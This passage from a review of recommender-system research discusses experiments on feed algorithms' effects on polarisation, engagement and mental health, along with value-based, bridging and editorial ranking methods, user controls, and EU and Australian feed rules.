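The measure of experience combined questions about meaningful connections, learning something useful, being negatively affected and seeing content that was bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes algorithms made users' reported experience worse. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that news about the other side may be a "downer". The challenge team also had no round of user testing in which to improve the algorithms. Add News was meant to increase people's knowledge of the news, but it did not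 make them significantly better at telling real headlines from false ones.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, and Stray and colleagues do not know why. The fall on Facebook was around 7%, because people averaged only about five and a half minutes a day there in the browser. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, which is true in minutes, but platforms make launch decisions on differences of a fraction of a percent, so Facebook would probably consider a 7% fall a large loss. The rise on X, of about 11%, is better evidence that a less polarising feed need not reduce use.

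### Well-being and mental health

None of the feed changes on X, Facebook or Reddit described so far had a detectable lasting effect on well-being. For Stray and colleagues' combined algorithms, the 95% interval is about −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably very small. But when Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on, the interval was about −0.04 to 0.10 on a scale where higher numbers mean lower well-being, so they could have missed moderate harm.

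Brief emotions are easier to change. Piccardi and colleagues placed short surveys inside the feed, and people who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. People who saw more hostile posts reported increases of about the same size. In a survey after the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in the emotions they associated with social media over the previous week.

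*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel better without abusive posts, and did find a lasting change, though in an unexpected direction. The researchers recruited 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For some of them, a browser extension hid every post and comment with a toxicity score above 0.33, meaning that a model predicted more than a third of human raters would call it toxic. Others saw their feeds unchanged or had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

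After six weeks, the filter had increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. On standard questionnaires, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by 1.0 out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so the increase is unlikely to have come from simply missing posts.

Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed part of people's social lives along with the abuse. If Ana's friend swears about a football result, the filter may hide the post, and Ana won't know what upset her friend. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, which supports this explanation. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, which is organised more around topics than personal ties.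 Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side.

The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. The 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, and the central estimate is surprisingly large for a change that left most of the feed in place. In an earlier experiment that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite, giving up Facebook entirely for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The result also seems to conflict with the lower anger that Piccardi and colleagues found, and with Stray and colleagues' Downrank Toxic algorithm, which had no effect on well-being. But those experiments moved posts down the feed instead of hiding them and did not measure clinical symptoms. The results could also be compatible, since a person could be less angry while scrolling and still feel lonelier over six weeks.

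Experiments in which people quit a platform give more consistent results. A second study, conducted before the 2020 election, found that quitting Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* also found that using the site lowered well-being, though it made people better informed about politics. These studies cannot isolate the effect of the recommender because they measure the effect of Facebook as a whole, including messages from friends, comparisons with other people's lives and the time it takes up.

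### Why the results differ

The main political results look inconsistent at first.

| Study | Change to the feed | Length | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, on X | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, on X | 7 weeks | Policy and news views 0.12 SD more conservative, polarisation unchanged |
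| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down, on X | 7 days | Opposing party rated 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added, on X | 7 days | Opposing party rated 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new algorithms, on Facebook, X and Reddit | 3 to 4 months | Polarisation 0.03 SD lower |

Whether users started with the algorithm on or off accounts for part of the pattern. Both studies that turned it off found no effect, and the one that turned it on found a change. However, most people in the last two studies were presumably used to algorithmic feeds, and their attitudes still changed. The type of change made to the feed may explain this. If Ana already follows an angry activist, a chronological feed will keep showing her his posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' extension would have moved the hostile ones out of sight.

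Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the parties are too settled to change much in a few weeks, while opinions on current events are easier to influence. This explanation fits their results, but Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party in a week. Those feelings may respond to posts that attack the other party but not to a general increase in conservative content.

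Some of the disagreement may be due to imprecise estimates. When X's algorithm was turned on, the interval for the effect on partisanship and affective polarisation ran from about −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations, so the study could have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

The platform may matter too, since the clearest effects come from X, where much of the conversation is political. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the weeks before the experiment, the reduction in polarisation fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The smaller sample made any effect harder to detect, so this does not show that the algorithms failed on Facebook and Reddit. When they excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate stayed at 0.027.

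Some experiments changed much more of what people saw than others. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from the visible part of the feed, while Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded sources by only a third. Very brief exposure may have little effect. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported "limited polarization effects" from short-term exposure to one-sided recommendations in experiments on YouTube. Stray and colleagues group this work with laboratory studies of simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to everyday use.

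Researchers proposed most of these explanations after seeing the results, and none of these experiments varied the proposed causes one at a time. An experiment that turned the algorithm on and off on two platforms at once, with the same survey, would separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the starting point.

### What experiments on individuals miss

All of these experiments compare people whose feeds were altered with people whose feeds were not, on a platform where almost everyone else's feed stays the same. They therefore miss effects that pass from one person to another. Suppose an altered feed leads Ana to share one hostile post a week instead of three. Her friends see fewer hostile posts, but the effect on friends outside the study is not measured. If some of her friends are in the control group, that group improves too, and the measured effect shrinks.

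These experiments also do not measure how ranking affects what creators post, as Milli and colleagues note of the study by Guess and colleagues. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects a platform-wide change to have larger effects than its experiment did, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt to the new ranking. This is reasonable but untested, and some might instead learn to write hostile posts that the classifier does not recognise.

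Browser extensions also can't change feeds in phone apps, and most social media use is on phones. Stray and colleagues accepted anyone who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, so some participants saw the old algorithm most of the time. If the average participant spent half their social media time on a phone and effects grow in proportion to exposure, changing the feed on every device would reduce polarisation by about 0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.03.

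The longest of these experiments lasted months, while many people have used algorithmic feeds for years. Multiplying the short-term effects would not give a realistic estimate of the long-term ones. If every seven weeks on X's algorithm moved people another 0.12 standard deviations, seven years would move them more than six, far beyond the range of ordinary opinion. The effect must level off at some point, and it might also fade as people get used to the feed or as the news changes. To measure the long-term effect, researchers would have to keep people on randomly assigned feeds for much longer, and the platform would probably change its algorithm in the meantime.

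## Changing what recommenders aim at

A platform that wants to serve users better can change a recommender's reward, change what the recommender observes, or let users choose a different system. It can change the reward by penalising shifts in users' preferences or by rewarding return visits, but both methods still rely on inferring what users want from their behaviour. It can also reward qualities of the posts themselves, such as the values they express or whether they appeal to people on both sides of a political divide.

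### Turning a value into a number

A ranking score can't use an idea like "caring" until someone has defined it, measured it in each post, checked the measurements and decided how much they should count. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, did this for all 19 values in Schwartz's scheme. They gave the language model GPT-4o a definition of each value, two examples and a post with its images and links. The model rated the post from 0 to 6 on every value, with 0 meaning that the post did not express the value or contradicted it. Each user has a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and the post's score for that user is

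score = Σ wₖ × vₖ

Here vₖ is the post's rating on value k and wₖ is the user's weight for it.

Suppose Ana gives caring a weight of 1, tradition 0.5, dominance −1 and every other value 0. A friend's photo of a loaf baked from a family recipe for a sick neighbour might rate 4 for caring and 2 for tradition, scoring 5. A stranger's post sneering at home bakers might rate 3 for dominance, scoring −3. A compilation of baking disasters expresses only pleasure, so it scores 0. The loaf ranks first, the compilation second and the sneering post last, no matter how likely Ana is to reply to that post.

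Whether this ranking reflects Ana's values depends partly on how accurate the ratings are. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) give reasons for more caution. They had 1,079 people rate the values expressed in 5,211 posts. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it strongly expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed substantially about whether it expressed humility. On average, two people's ratings of the same post had a rank correlation of only 0.201. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and a person's was 0.165, so a user would tend to agree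 with the model slightly less than with a stranger.

The two results are compatible because a model can come close to the average rating without matching any particular person's view. The correlations are also low partly because most posts are rated 0 on most values, so a small change can reorder the whole list. Training the model on posts that people agreed about raised the correlation to 0.294. Adjusting its ratings to each person's answers to 25 questions raised it to 0.334, but few users are likely to answer that many questions before they open a feed.

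### Feeds ranked by users' chosen values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their own values. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's For You feed on X. The participant then saw the top 20 posts from each of two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by the participant's values.

In the first experiment, 141 people completed a questionnaire about their values, and the researchers ranked posts for each person by one of their most important values at a time. Participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 90% of the time when the value was caring, but only 47% when it was interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others.

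In the second experiment, 250 people set their own weights with sliders. Some could move one slider, others up to five, and others all 19. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 61.5% of the time. If people who could not tell the feeds apart guessed at random, the two groups would have truly recognised their feed in about 45% and 23% of trials. Recognition did not fall significantly further as people moved more sliders.

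People may recognise a feed without preferring it. The experiments did not test whether people would choose the value-ranked feed for everyday use, use X less, or feel better afterwards. Each person took part in a single session, so any loss of engagement is unknown.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the two orders for the 47 people who could move every slider. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings, averaged 0.06. They conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see. But randomly shuffling the posts would also give an average close to 0, so the result shows that the two orders were nearly unrelated, not that X's order worked against users' values.

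The scoring rule tends to raise posts that express strong values, a side effect that users may not expect. In the re-ranked feeds, all 19 values became more prominent on average. Ana's baking disasters would drop below any post that expressed even a little caring, although she never asked for fewer of them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that platforms would probably combine values with engagement, which would keep some of these posts near the top, but platforms would again have to decide how to weigh the two.

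A more serious objection is that people may see only posts that reinforce their own outlook. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose limiting how far anyone can change the prevalence of a value. For example, if at least 2% of posts express tradition in nine out of ten users' feeds, the platform could stop Ana from reducing her share below 2%. Somebody would have to set the limit, so Ana's feed would still reflect the platform's values as well as her own. A platform or government could also use the method to impose its own weights on everyone.

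Creators would have an incentive to imitate the values that the model scores. A bakery could raise its score for caring by adding a line about looking after one another to every advertisement. Personal weights make this less effective than gaming a single formula, because a phrase that helps with Ana may do nothing for her neighbour. But many users are likely to choose similar values, so the same phrase could still work on many of them.

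### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of. It needs more than a count of approvals, because the larger or more active side would dominate the count. Suppose 80% of the people who rate posts in a town's feed lean left and 20% lean right:

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Overall approval | Average of the two sides |
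|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing mayor | 80% | 10% | 66% | 45% |
| Report on road repairs | 55% | 50% | 54% | 52.5% |

The attack wins on overall approval, but the report wins if both sides count equally. A platform doesn't have to ask anyone about their politics to make this correction. It can use a version of matrix factorisation that separates a post's broad appeal from its appeal to one side:

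predicted approval = reader's leniency + post's broad appeal + (reader's position × post's position)

The algorithm estimates all these quantities from the pattern of ratings. If left-leaning readers are at −1, right-leaning readers are at 1 and nobody is unusually lenient, the attack has a broad appeal of 0.45 and a position of −0.35. The formula gives 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 for left-leaning readers and 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10 for right-leaning readers. The platform ranks posts by broad appeal and ignores the last term. X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts, uses a similar model to decide which notes to display.

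The ranking can depend on the formula. If everyone on the left approved of the attack, its average would rise to 55% and it would overtake the report without gaining any support from the right. Multiplying the two approval rates penalizes low approval on either side more heavily, and would keep the report ahead with a score of 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275, compared with 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 for the attack.

A platform can also use a language model to detect qualities in posts, such as curiosity and compassion, that are thought to help people get along. This works for new posts that nobody has rated, but it relies on a prediction rather than evidence that both sides approve. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, neither of the two algorithms that relied on bridging alone reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount.

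Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest bridging as a remedy for feeds that only show users posts they agree with, since it can bring in posts that express opposing values but are still widely appreciated. The main objection is that broad approval is not the same as truth or importance. A false belief that both sides share would rank high, while an accurate report of discrimination against a small group might rank low because many people would prefer not to hear about it. The method also has to prioritise some divides over others, because a post that unites left and right may still divide people by religion or between town and country.

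Bridging is harder to game than a count of likes because a post needs support from people who usually disagree. Someone could still create accounts that behave like the other side for a few weeks, then use them to approve the posts they want to promote. A platform can make this harder by giving new accounts little weight, but this also reduces the influence of genuine newcomers.

### A publisher's own priorities

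A newspaper may want its recommender to reflect its editors' judgement about the mix of news, sport and entertainment. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, describe a method, NAILS, that adjusts an existing model's predictions without retraining it. If each article belongs to one category, the adjustment is

new probability ∝ original probability × (target share of category ÷ current share of category)

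The ∝ sign means the results are then rescaled to add up to 100% for each reader. Suppose the model gives entertainment 40% of its total probability across all readers and news 20%, while the editors want 20% for entertainment and 40% for news. Before rescaling, the method halves the probability of every entertainment article and doubles that of every news article.

If Ana had a 6% chance of reading about a celebrity baker and a 2% chance of reading about the budget, these become 3% and 4% before rescaling, so the budget story now ranks above the baker story. For a reader who started at 10% and 1%, they become 5% and 2%, and the baker story still ranks higher. The recommendations therefore remain personal even though the target is the same for everyone.

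Publishers can choose a milder version by mixing the old and new probabilities. With an equal mix, and ignoring the rescaling, Ana's figures are 4.5% for the baker and 3% for the budget, so the baker ranks first again, as it did originally.

Kruse and colleagues tested the method on logs covering more than a million users of the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. They used two targets, the mix of categories in editors' article lists and a mix that gave every category an equal share. They measured mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the recommended articles match the target mix exactly.

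Recommending the ten articles NAILS scored highest for each reader cut the average mismatch with the editorial target from 3.80 to 3.42 at best. An older method, which builds each list article by article to match the target, cut it to 0.50. The comparison somewhat disadvantages NAILS, which is designed to produce the right mix across all readers rather than for each one. NAILS needs much less computation than the older method when a reader opens the page, and it recommended a wider range of articles.

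Moving towards the editors' mix made the model slightly better at predicting clicks, while moving towards equal shares generally made it worse. Any loss of engagement may therefore depend more on the target than on the method. These results come from logged data, and Kruse and colleagues say the long-term effects on real readers still need study.

Categories are a crude way to express editorial values, because a newspaper could meet its target for news with ten stories about the same scandal. The objection that editors impose their taste is weaker for a newspaper than for a social network, because people who open a newspaper have already chosen its editors to some extent.

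### Instructions in ordinary language

A platform can let the recommender observe what users say they want, instead of changing the reward directly. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a post in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues that people feel less agency as software gets better at predicting what they want.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Princeton that builds a feed entirely from such instructions. It works on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. If Ana asks for posts about bread and baking science but no arguments about diets, a language model suggests accounts, searches and existing feeds to draw from, and lists what to include or avoid. Ana can edit all of these. The system then collects recent posts, and the model scores each from 0 to 10. Posts Ana strongly prefers get 8 to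 10, posts she wants less often get 1 or 2, and posts she never wants get 0, which removes them.

Bonsai finally ranks the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions that Ana chooses. Engagement can still affect the ranking, because popularity counts each like as 1, each reply as 2 and each repost as 3. But Bonsai doesn't use Ana's own likes to work out what she wants. One participant was glad that they could like or repost something without worrying about how it would change the feed.

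Fifteen people used the system for a median of 11 days. They built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter something out. One participant wanted researchers' posts about their work but not their posts about politics, which following or muting an account cannot achieve. Seven other people judged posts from 14 of the feeds against the written instructions. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant, 16% as not relevant and 7% as posts the system should have excluded.

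These figures do not show that Bonsai is better than an ordinary feed, because the judges did not rate one for comparison. All but one of the participants were academics, and they had volunteered to try a new way of building feeds. Even so, the effort put many of them off:

- Four spent considerable time improving their feeds and thought it was worthwhile.
- Five liked their first feed well enough and made few changes.
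- Six found that the first feed did not meet their expectations, and either stopped using it or built another.

Some participants also struggled to say what they wanted. One could not define which promotional posts were annoying, and another found it hard to describe a sense of humour. A third felt uneasy about writing rules for which news to see, despite believing that ordinary feeds also create echo chambers. El Malki and colleagues suggest combining instructions with what the system learns from behaviour. Some participants wanted to give examples of posts instead of describing them.

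### Controls on the large platforms

Meta has introduced several controls of this kind. On Threads, its text-based network, users can ask for more or less of something by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes the feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says the company rejects requests for material it does not allow, does not recommend or has too little of. Posts that appear because of a request are labelled as such.

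Instagram lets users add or remove interests for its short videos. RTTNews reports in *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* that Instagram extended this control to everyone in the United States after testing it on a smaller group. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook's October 2026 controls work through a chatbot. According to Trattner, Meta says that Facebook's recommendations can change within the same session.

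These controls take less effort than building a feed with Bonsai, but people still have to find and use them. According to a short news summary from AllMind AI, users have seldom adjusted manual controls, and Meta expected Instagram's new one to lower engagement slightly, if at all. The summary gives no figures, so it is weak evidence for either claim. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, lists designing controls that people will use among the field's open problems.

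### When instructions and behaviour conflict

If a platform treats a user's instruction as one more signal, later behaviour can outweigh it. Suppose Ana asks for fewer videos of baking disasters, and the app halves their scores. A disaster video that would have scored 0.12 now scores 0.06, below a sourdough video at 0.08. Over the next week she watches two disaster videos to the end, and the model raises its prediction for the next one. That video would score 0.20, or 0.10 after halving, so it returns to the top of her feed even though the app is still applying her instruction.

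Trattner argues that a request to pause or remove a topic should work for a stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article shouldn't end the pause. If a user makes a softer request to see less of something, the platform could still adapt to their behaviour, as long as it explains this. He also wants platforms to let people remove one inferred interest without losing the others, and to tell them what will replace it.

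A fixed rule has its own drawbacks. Ana might change her mind and forget she had set one. The system also has to decide which videos the rule covers, and a serious lesson on why loaves collapse could look much like a video of a baking disaster. Trattner therefore suggests that platforms show users how they have interpreted a request and let them correct it.

Existing controls often do less than their names suggest. TikTok says that its topic controls do not entirely remove a subject. Instagram's reset clears the feed's recommendations, but personalisation begins again from whatever the user does next. If Ana still watches videos of baking disasters late at night, a reset may only delay their return.

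Users disagree about how well the controls work. One participant in the Bonsai study said that asking Twitter for less of something had made no difference, and another said the same of Bluesky. A third had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts, but thought "not interested" worked well on Twitter. Such reports are a poor measure of a control's effect, because people may not notice the posts it removes, or may remember the few that get through.

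Trattner calls for tests that follow a correction over time, to see whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline. Researchers could give pairs of automated accounts the same history, have one account in each pair use "show less", and then make both behave identically. If baking disasters fell from 10% to 4% of recommendations in the accounts that used "show less" and from 10% to 8% in the others, the feature would account for four of the six percentage points of the drop in the first group.

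### Choosing a different system

Users can also avoid a recommender's aims by switching to a simpler feed, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives them some rights to do so. As Trattner explains, Article 27 requires the online platforms it covers to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order content, users must be able to choose and change the order directly. Article 38 requires very large platforms and very large search engines to provide an option without profiling in each of their recommenders.

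A platform could offer an option without profiling by showing videos in chronological order or by showing everyone the same popular videos. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* directs people who want short videos that are not personalised to the search feature in the Feeds tab. This provides videos without profiling, but Ana has to think of something to search for.

Neither article requires platforms to offer a full reset, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent resets, as well as feedback controls with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors. According to Trattner, the Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could cover unfair personalisation.

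A right to switch helps only people who use it, so the default matters more than the list of options. If one user in twenty ever changes the setting, an algorithmic default leaves 95% of people on the algorithmic feed and a chronological default leaves 95% on the chronological one. Australia has proposed changing the default. In September 2026 its government was moving ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds something that users opt into, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*

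Platforms object that people say they prefer chronological feeds but use them less. El Malki and colleagues cite figures that support the claim about use, and platforms would consider the losses enormous. In November 2021, a group of Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

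Hutchinson asks whether less scrolling would be bad for anyone except the platforms. That depends on what people would no longer see. Ana might miss out on the baking disasters that keep her up late, or on a bread course she would have loved.

Making chronological feeds the default would also expose more people to their faults. These feeds favour accounts that post often, and during the 2020 US election they showed Facebook and Instagram users more untrustworthy content than the usual feed did. A new default would not necessarily change existing users' attitudes, since switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political views in the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. It might matter more for new users, because they would choose whom to follow before an algorithm had recommended any accounts to them.
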